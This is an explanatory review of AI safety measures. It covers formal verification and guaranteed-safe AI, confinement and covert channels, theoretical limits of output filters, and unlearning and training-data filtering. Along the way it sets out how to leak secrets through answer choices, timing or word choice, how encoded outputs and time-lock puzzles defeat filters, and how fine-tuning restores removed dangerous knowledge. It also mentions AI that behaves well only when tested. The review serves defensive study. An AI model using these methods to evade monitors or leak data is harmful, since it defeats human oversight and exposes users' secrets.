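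Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a problem outside Lean's kernel. A Lean function for extracting part of a text gave a different answer when compiled than its logical definition did. Trail of Bits used the two answers to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and so "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof needs an option that adds the compiler to the trusted computing base, and anyone can detect its use by asking Lean to list the proof's axioms.

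These bugs don't cast doubt on established results checked in Lean, because an attack requires a proof built to exploit a particular bug. They matter more to people who want to accept proofs from an AI system they don't trust, since it might produce such a proof. Lean's developers fixed all of the bugs soon after receiving the reports.

### Cheaper proofs and harder specifications

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) explains that formal verification used to be rare mainly because people had to write the proofs by hand. The researchers gave Claude Code, a general programming agent, entire lemmas to prove (the intermediate results that make up a larger proof), and they report better results than with systems built for proving.

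*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a similar project, in which Claude Code developed a proof that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. The researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the result, but rarely had to explain the reasoning. Because a separate program checks each step, people can use such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.

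A checker can reject an invalid proof, but it can't verify that the specification expresses what people want. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that writing a specification, unlike proving a theorem, means translating an informal intention into precise logic.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) measured how much a correct specification matters when agents fix real software problems. Agents did no better when they had to write their own specification and verify their code against it. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the share of problems solved rose from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification system. The agents could usually write code that satisfied their own specification and prove that it did, so the main weakness was the specifications they wrote.

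*LiveFMBench* (2026) also found that AI systems still fail to write correct specifications, and that their errors can be hard to notice. One common error is omitting a frame condition, which states what the program must leave unchanged. Suppose a specification for deleting an email requires only that the chosen message be gone afterwards. A program that empties the entire mailbox satisfies this specification, and an AI could produce a valid proof that it does.

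As proofs take less work to produce, it should become practical to verify many more of the programs that enforce restrictions. Human review of the specification also becomes more important. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects trust to come to rest mainly on specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is developing tools that help people audit both, for example by showing them surprising cases that a specification allows.

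### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system's effects on the world will be safe, as well as that the code around it is correct. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose doing this with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
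- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model.

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the car, the road, the weather and other drivers. The specification might limit the probability of a collision. Engineers could check that the whole car meets this limit even if they could not specify exactly how its neural network should recognise a pedestrian.

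Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody understands, a set of cause-and-effect models that experts have checked, or a model derived from the laws of physics. A specification could be a few handwritten rules or, at the extreme, a complete account of what people want in every situation. The verifier could range from informal testing to a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count only the more rigorous versions as guaranteed safe.

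Advocates of proof argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for very capable systems, partly because a system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Their approach does not require anyone to understand how the AI works internally, as long as the verifier can check the AI's output.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related proposal in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, engineers would build complex systems from simpler parts with their own proofs, starting with sensors, memory and processors. The proofs have to cover the hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Possible products include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Engineers would also replace neural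 networks with ordinary, verified code where they could.

A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps justifies believing that the system will be safe with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the proof guarantees only about a 37% chance of safety over 1,000 steps, though the true chance may be higher.

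### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) argues that formal verification will not produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near future. One objection is that proofs apply to symbols rather than to physical things. Engineers formally verified software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proofs did not cover the landing itself. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

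Dickson also doubts that anyone can build accurate enough models or collect the data those models need. Dickson argues that to prove a DNA sequence is harmless, scientists would have to simulate its effects on an entire human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. If engineers need to know only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees, they can use a model that allows every temperature the machine might reach, plus some that it won't. A proof that holds for all of these also holds for the temperatures the machine does reach. For a virus, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would require a model of only a tiny patch of the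 cell's surface, although the check would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

The reply shows that Dickson's whole-body simulation is not always necessary, but the proof it relies on instead is narrower. That proof covers only whether a virus can enter a cell unaided, so it would not rule out Dickson's example of someone inserting a harmful sequence directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists would also have to show by experiment that the model of the cell's surface leaves out no important interaction. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers such proofs far beyond current biology.

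Dickson also writes that supporters of the approach mostly expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe rightly objects that this is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specifications may allow a stated probability of harm. Dickson's description better fits some of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, such as a synthesiser that "provably cannot" make a pathogen.

Another disagreement is about how much AI can help. In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would probably make proofs easier to find, but saw little evidence that it would soon help much with models and specifications. Results from SWE-Proof and LiveFMBench support this distinction, at least for software. Ammann expects AI to help experts write models and find mistakes in them, while people remain responsible for checking the result.

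Finally, Dickson asks how anyone could know that a machine matches the one in its proof and has no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. This could work, but it adds the hardware and the cryptography to the trusted computing base.

The approach suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and Ammann does not present it as a solution to every AI risk. It is not promising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. Ammann also wants to use it to contain AI systems that might manipulate the people who talk to them. A commenter on the article asks how anyone could write the model of human psychology that this would need.

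Ammann suggests a method that avoids the need for such a model in some cases. If a verifier can prove that an answer is correct and that no other answer is possible, the AI can only give that answer or decline, which leaves it almost no room to hide a message in what it writes. This is a strong restriction, but most useful requests, such as asking for a summary of Project X, have many acceptable answers.

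Ammann also recommends monitoring a system as it runs and switching to a simpler backup if events depart from the world model. The guarantee is conditional on that model, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. This answers an objection in another comment that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. Ammann's 2026 plan describes such monitoring as defence in depth.

### ARIA's change of direction

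The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA described the programme's original aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped to demonstrate this approach in physical applications and encourage people to deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

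The programme has since cancelled its machine-learning branch and moved £18 million from it into verification tools. It also dropped a planned second phase of physical applications to concentrate first on cybersecurity. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, explains that AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

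ARIA still hopes to extend verification to energy, transport and other physical systems, either before the programme ends in 2027 or afterwards. For now it is focusing on software, where engineers already have exact models and a successful example in seL4. According to Ammann, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, among them a helicopter that can carry a crew.

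### Proving a gate around the model

Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish between proving what a system outputs for each input and proving what happens in the world as a result. Only the second kind needs a world model. An engineer can therefore prove a useful property of the software around a language model without predicting what the model will write or what people will do with its output.

Suppose that the office assistant may send email only to Maya, its user's manager. The engineer puts the rule in a small program, or gate, that examines every request to send email. The specification might be:

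For every email e, if the gate allows e, then recipients(e) = {Maya's address}

The proof assumes that the language model could request anything, just as the seL4 proof does for programs that run on the kernel. It therefore remains valid if an attacker takes complete control of the model or the developer replaces it with a more capable one. Engineers could verify the policy checks in FIDES in the same way, although that proof would have to assume that the labels are accurate.

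Even this short specification could be wrong. If "recipients" covers only the main address field, the gate may allow a blind copy to an attacker. If Maya's account automatically forwards her mail outside the company, a secret can still get out even when the gate works as specified. The proof also has to cover every route to the mail server, or the assistant might bypass the gate. An engineer can check all three points by examining the company's systems.

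A DNA synthesiser could have a similar gate. Engineers could plausibly prove that its software refuses every sequence on a fixed list, since this involves only comparing strings of letters. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and a new pathogen might not be on it. To prove that the machine will never make anything harmful, engineers would need a model of what each possible sequence could do in a living body.

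An agent with web access might send requests that look ordinary but trigger a bug in somebody else's server. Proving that this can never happen would require an accurate model of every server the agent can reach, including bugs that nobody has found. To prove instead that a gate blocks all of the agent's web requests, an engineer needs to model only the gate and the computer it runs on.

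## Limits that theory sets on restriction

An engineer can prove that a gate blocks all of an agent's web requests, but an agent that can send nothing is useless. If the agent can send even a single number, it can use that number to leak part of a secret. Computer scientists have studied since the 1970s what restriction can achieve in such cases. Some of their results are impossibility theorems, which people often quote without stating the assumptions.

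### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the data reaching the program's owner. If the program gives wrong answers, the customer at least has evidence of the fault, whereas a leak usually leaves no evidence.

An operating system can block simple leaks, such as when the program saves the data in a file that the program's owner can read or sends the owner a message. Other leaks use something the owner is supposed to receive. For example, the owner needs a copy of the customer's bill, and the program could encode data in the amount.

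The program could also alternate between heavy and light use of the machine while another program watches for the slowdowns. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning a route that nobody intended for communication. Making the slowdowns smaller leaves the channel open, because as long as they have some effect, the program can encode its message so that it gets through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

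Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would prevent all of this, but Lampson considered that rule "quite impractical", because even reading a file involves the operating system. The alternative rule, called masking, has the customer determine everything the program puts into these channels. The customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system would hold the program to a fixed pace. If that is too burdensome, the customer can accept some leakage and limit the channels' capacity, the amount of information they can carry.

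Lampson argued from examples and offered no theorem. Masking works only for channels that somebody has identified, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. The seL4 proofs have this kind of gap because they leave out timing channels.

### Counting the bits

Engineers can calculate the capacity of a simple channel. If a model can give one of k different answers, then n answers carry at most this many bits:

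n × log₂ k

A model that must choose each answer from eight options can pass at most 3 bits per answer, because 2³ = 8. An attacker who sees 86 answers could therefore receive up to 258 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key. The model would have to know the key and choose its answers to encode it, perhaps because of a planted instruction.

The count of possible responses has to include every difference the attacker can observe. If a model that chooses among eight answers may also decline, it has nine options, and 100 responses can carry about 317 bits. If it always answers but the attacker can tell whether each answer came early or late, there are 16 possibilities, and 100 responses can carry 400 bits. The application can remove the extra bit per answer by releasing answers at fixed times, which is a form of masking.

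*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) argues that any claim about a covert channel is a claim about its capacity and needs a number. That capacity is hard to keep small when an agent writes freely. Suppose a summary of Project X has 20 places where either of two words would do equally well. Those choices can carry 20 bits without changing the meaning, so 13 summaries could contain the whole key. A real summary offers far more such choices.

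### When one bit is enough

Limiting how much information a system can leak does not always limit the harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out that an ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a record, but a capable agent can work out which part that is. One bit is enough to reveal whether someone has a particular diagnosis. Two agents might not need to agree on a code beforehand, because both may recognise the same fact as the one that matters.

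According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity therefore supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these is true:

- The sender is not strategic, so it won't pick out the most damaging fact.
- The sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same fact.
- The remaining capacity is too small to carry the most damaging fact.

The last condition is easy to meet when the harm depends on leaking a large amount of data. A one-megabyte customer database holds about eight million bits, so leaking all of it at 3 bits per answer would take about 2.7 million answers. A diagnosis can be leaked in a few bits, so meeting the condition requires closing the channel almost completely.

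The note's argument is theoretical, and it cites only preliminary evidence that today's agents can coordinate in this way. But an attacker who can plant an instruction can tell the model which fact to leak and how to signal it, so the danger does not depend on agents colluding by themselves.

### Whether a permission can spread

Permissions often change while a system is running. Users share files, programs start other programs, and one change may make another possible. An engineer who gives an agent access to a folder would like to know whether someone who shouldn't have that access could ever get it.

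Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented permissions as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is a file or other object, and each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present and then adds or deletes rights, rows or columns. For example, Sam creates a file called Data and gives Joe the right to read it. If only a file's owner can grant rights to it, Joe cannot pass that right on. (Joe might still copy the contents into a new file and share that. The table tracks rights rather than information, so it does not solve Lampson's problem.)

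The three proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a given right could ever appear in a cell that did not have it before. Such a question is called undecidable. Their proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for every program and input.

Harrison and colleagues showed that a permission table can simulate any program. Each row stands for one cell of the program's memory, and the rights in it record the symbol stored there. Another right marks the program's current position and state, and each command carries out one step. They arranged the commands so that one right appears only if the program reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict whether that right would appear could also determine whether any given program stops, which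 no algorithm can do.

This proof depends on a table that can grow without limit. If no command can create new rows or columns, an algorithm can answer the question, although the work may become impractical for large tables. An algorithm can also answer it if each command makes only a single change. Tripunitara and Li later found an error in part of the analysis of that case and published a corrected proof. Harrison and colleagues thought single-change systems were too limited to be realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, describes a more encouraging result from the same year, a specific system presented by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in which the time needed to answer the question grows only in proportion to the system's size.

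An engineer can still prove that a particular system is safe despite the theorem, but the theorem is a good reason to keep permissions simple. If the office assistant has a fixed list of permissions and no request can change the list, its permissions cannot spread. If it can share folders, create accounts and start other agents with their own permissions, the engineer may have to examine long chains of changes, and no tool can handle every possible case.

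### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to the kind of superintelligent AI that worried Bostrom. It defines containment as a control that stops a program whenever the program would harm people and otherwise lets it run. Such a control requires a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always predicts correctly whether program R will cause harm when given input D.

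Suppose that such a procedure exists. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, isolated from the outside world.
2. Do something that harms people.

The new program reaches the second step only if T stops, so it is harmful exactly when T stops. The procedure for predicting harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

This shows that nobody can predict harm for every possible program. To extend the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program on any input. They accept that approximate methods may work, but with an error rate that can be small and never zero. They also dismiss formal verification here, because it works only for restricted classes of programs and they think a superintelligence would have to be more general.

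*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that engineers need to understand particular programs, not every possible one. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers could also design an AI that surpasses people at all the tasks people routinely face but does not run arbitrary programs.

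The objection is correct about the logic, but it does not show that anyone can verify a trained model in practice. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may have unintended consequences that are hard to foresee. Some current agents also come close to the original assumption, because they write and run whatever code they choose. It is safer not to rely on predicting what that code will do.

An engineer can often stop a forbidden action without having to predict it. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, distinguish a guard, which examines a program or text beforehand, from a monitor, which watches a program's actions as it runs. No guard can determine for every program, from its text, whether it will ever try to send an email, but a monitor can stop a program when it tries, without blocking anything else. For this to work perfectly, the engineer has to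 list the forbidden actions, and the monitor has to see every action and be able to stop it.

An email gate is a monitor of this kind. It has no advantage over a guard when the action is allowed but its content may be harmful. To decide whether a particular message to Maya is harmful, the gate has to judge what the text means, as a guard does.

### Filtering by meaning

Many AI companies use filters to judge whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. Amer and colleagues call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and allows every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. An exact filter can therefore enforce a list of banned phrases, but not a ban on all programs that would do something harmful when run, because identifying those programs would again require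 solving the halting problem. Any filter that blocks all such programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

Real models have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite. In principle, an exact filter could be an enormous list of forbidden texts, although nobody may know how to write it. The theorem also rules out only a general guarantee of perfection. It sets no minimum error rate for ordinary use, so it is compatible with a filter that is wrong once in a million times.

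*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves a different result that does apply to outputs of limited length. A user can ask the model to encode its answer in a way the user can reverse. If the original answer is forbidden because of its meaning, the encoded version should be forbidden too, since the user can recover the same content. But a filter that sees only the output cannot tell which code the user is using, and any text might stand for a forbidden one under some code. The filter would therefore have to block everything or allow everything.

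The all-or-nothing conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The model must be able to apply any code correctly, and the filter must treat a text as forbidden if it could hide something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not cover filters that also read the user's instructions, which may reveal the code.

### Harm assembled from permitted parts

A filter may classify every answer correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts", in which users request several ordinary pieces of software in separate conversations and then combine them into a malicious program. Each piece has legitimate uses, so a filter that checks each conversation separately has no good basis for blocking it.

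In the extreme case, a filter allows only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". The user asks the model to write a forbidden text, convert it to ones and zeros, and report one digit in each conversation. A page of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 16,000 answers. This is a version of Lampson's confinement problem in which the user extracts the information.

This kind of attack is also limited because the user has to know how to divide the task and reassemble the parts, which may be the difficult step. For example, a model that will supply any letter of the alphabet reveals nothing to a user who doesn't already know which letters to ask for.

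A developer can gain more certainty by approving every possible answer in advance. Glukhov and colleagues suggest templates such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]", with the variable parts handled separately. If the list is short enough, people can check each template and perhaps the ways users might combine them. At the extreme, the developer could replace the model with a table of approved questions and answers, but the table would be much less useful than the model.

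### Filters weaker than the model

A filter usually has to be cheaper to run than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can be enough to defeat it. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the version they use, the solver has to find

r^(2^t) mod n

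This means starting with a number r, squaring it t times and keeping the remainder after division by n. The person who makes the puzzle chooses n as the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q, which provide a shortcut. Suppose p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The exponent is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Anyone who knows the primes can divide it by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60 and use only the remainder, which is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Everyone else has to square ten times to get the same answer. Real puzzles use far more squarings, and primes so large that nobody can feasibly find them from n.

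Language models make random choices when they write. An attacker can have a model write a prompt, but replace the random numbers behind those choices with a puzzle and an encrypted request. Both look random, so the prompt looks ordinary. The target model recovers the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

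The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. It also constructs a model that looks for hidden requests and follows them, behaviour that Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They argue that weaknesses which seem artificial in theory have led to real attacks, and cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

The same paper proves a similar result for filters that read the model's answers, even when the filter is more powerful than the model. In that proof, an answer counts as harmful because it contains a message that no efficient filter can extract. This case is further from ordinary misuse, because a person would also need a shortcut to read the message.

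The theorems of Ball and colleagues support the conclusion that no efficient filter can protect every possible model. This is narrower than their own conclusion, that developers cannot achieve safety with filters outside the model. The theorems do not show that the models people use today have a weakness that such filters would miss, or how often real filters fail. They also concern judging text, so they do not apply to restrictions on what a system is authorized to do.

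### Setting a limit on leakage

Only a system with no effect on the world can be fully secure. If nobody sees its answers and nothing responds to its actions, it can't leak a secret or mislead anyone, but it also can't help anyone. Every useful output brings some risk, which a designer can limit but not remove.

For a secret such as an encryption key, a designer can calculate the most that a model could leak. Suppose a model knows a 256-bit key and gives one of eight answers, or three bits, at fixed times. If the company replaces the key after every 40 answers, an attacker can learn at most 120 bits of any one key, leaving at least 136 unknown, which is far too many to guess. This limit holds even if the attacker controls the model completely, as long as the designer has counted every channel through which information can leave.

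The same approach cannot protect the diagnosis, because a single answer may reveal it. The designer has to withhold the diagnosis from any model whose answers an attacker might see. The answers cannot leak the diagnosis if the model receives neither the diagnosis nor any information that depends on it.

A limit can't be defined by counting bits when the danger lies in what an answer means. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning state which errors are acceptable, at what rate, under what conditions of use and against which attackers. A designer can also try to keep harmful information from reaching the model. This is fairly simple for a diagnosis, which the application can leave out of the model's input, but much harder for dangerous knowledge learned in training.

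## Removing dangerous knowledge from the model itself

The gates, labels and filters described so far all run in software around the model. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the learned parameters that encode its abilities) or a thief copies them, anyone who has them can run the model without these protections, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection either, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with a small amount of further training, called fine-tuning, which leaves the model's own ability as the only limit.

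Reducing a model's abilities also helps a developer who keeps the weights private, because attackers sometimes get past refusal training and filters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* argues that controlling what a model knows would be more robust. A developer can try to remove knowledge from a finished model, or prevent the model from learning it.

### Unlearning after training

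Removing knowledge from a finished model, known as unlearning, is attractive because retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive. In 2024, Li and colleagues introduced a widely used method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It trains the model so that text on a dangerous subject produces internal activity pointing in a random direction, while other text produces the same activity as before. They also released WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge that is related to weapons and hacking but harmless in itself.

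The knowledge was easy to recover. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes tests by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. They also restored knowledge without changing the weights, by blocking certain directions in the model's internal activity. The model then scored 64.7% on WMDP's biology questions, slightly above its 64.4% before unlearning. They concluded that unlearning mainly hides knowledge, much as refusal training does.

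Some methods seem to prevent removed knowledge from being recovered only because they have wrecked the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a modest retraining attack on 11 altered versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The version altered with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one altered with an RMU variant regained 30. Other versions regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed.

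In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as capital cities and the programming language Perl, from models with up to 8 billion parameters. None of their methods removed an ability both selectively and durably. After the deepest RMU edits, models ranked the right completion first for only 47% to 60% of the geographical facts. But when the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate answer, the models gave the true answer the highest probability of "yes" for every fact tested. A developer who used only one kind of question could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

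Programming skill was also hard to remove cleanly. Proud and Fram could weaken a model's Perl skill without much damage to its other skills by editing only one of its 36 layers, but training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost skill. In eight of the ten runs that edited every layer, the model's skill in another language, Bash, fell below the permitted limit before its Perl skill fell to the target.

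Saving the model can undo some of the unlearning. Developers often train at high numerical precision and release the weights in a format with fewer digits, which rounds away small changes. In two early experiments, unlearning lowered the probability the model gave to correct Perl programs, but the drop was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the versions still in training. Developers should therefore test the exact file they plan to release.

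### Filtering documents before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, left the dangerous material out of the training data instead. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter had two stages:

1. Ordinary software searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which had about 6,000 entries according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a web summary of the project. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.
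2. A small classifier read the rest and judged whether each document contained the target knowledge or only ordinary biology.

The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of those in the main phase of training.

They also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options. In the test without options, the filtered models scored at about chance. These models showed no noticeable loss in common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

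The filtered models also withstood much more fine-tuning than earlier safeguards, which had failed within several hundred steps, often far fewer. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not give them the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text.

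O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since producing WMDP's texts and questions cost over $200,000. Filtering therefore makes an attack more expensive but not impossible.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut the model's advantage over random guessing by a third, and harmless abilities did not drop significantly. Adding the classifier that had scored best on artificial test documents did not improve the real filter.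 The researchers suggest that real training documents may differ too much from the artificial ones.

Outsiders know little about how much filtering companies do. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", out of its open-weight model's training data. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind Deep Ignorance, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexually explicit material from a new model's training data, but leaves filters for individual harms to future training.

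### Filtering individual tokens

A mostly harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences, and removing the whole document also removes the useful ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

The researchers labelled a sample of text by checking which tokens activated the medical features of an existing model. They then trained a small classifier on this sample to flag medical tokens. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. When they trained the main model, they either kept the flagged tokens in its input without training it to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

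The placeholder worked better. With it, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the largest model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering also slightly reduced their knowledge of biology.

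Filtering a subject out of a model's training data doesn't prevent the model from learning to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the models trained with placeholders refused medical questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of other questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily learn to distinguish subjects it has seen in training from those it hasn't.

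Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When the researchers introduced errors into their classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses more useful knowledge.

### Confining a topic to removable parameters

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make removal less sensitive to labelling errors. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the model for the dangerous subject. Gradients are the calculated adjustments that training makes to each parameter, and the method controls which of them take effect:

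- For text labelled dangerous, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved parameters change.
- For text labelled safe, the software switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- For unlabelled text, all the parameters train normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method still works when some labels are missing, because the reserved parameters come to specialise in the subject and unlabelled text about it then changes mainly those parameters.

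Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens.

They also used gradient masking to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the knowledge, compared with 50 after RMU. It took just as long after strict filtering, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Gradient masking preserved more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than strict filtering did, but needed 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers describe the results as a proof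 of concept.

The idea goes back to *Gradient Routing* (2024), which tried to confine knowledge of virology to one part of a 700-million-parameter model by labelling only 20 tokens, such as "DNA" and "vaccine". The newest version, GRAM, has several removable modules. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching these on or off produces 16 versions of the model from a single training run, so a developer could give a biosecurity laboratory the virology module without giving it to everyone.

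GRAM closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and did better when only half of the training data had labels. In that case, the model with its modules removed predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. However, the simulated attackers had only about half a million tokens for fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about how GRAM would perform against a well-supplied attacker. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

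### How much retraining restores the knowledge

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the filtered-out documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then fine-tuned models of about one billion parameters on medical papers until each matched an unfiltered model at predicting such papers.

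The table compares the methods by their increase in loss over the unfiltered model before the attack. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers.

| Method | Medical tokens needed for recovery | Added loss, medical questions | Added loss, biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 |
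| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 |

RMU had the largest effect on medical questions before the attack but was among the easiest to undo. Suppression needed about 20 times as much retraining as document filtering alone, and did only a little more damage to biology. But two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. By the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model had also lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions. (These totals are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, because the researchers measured recovery differently.)

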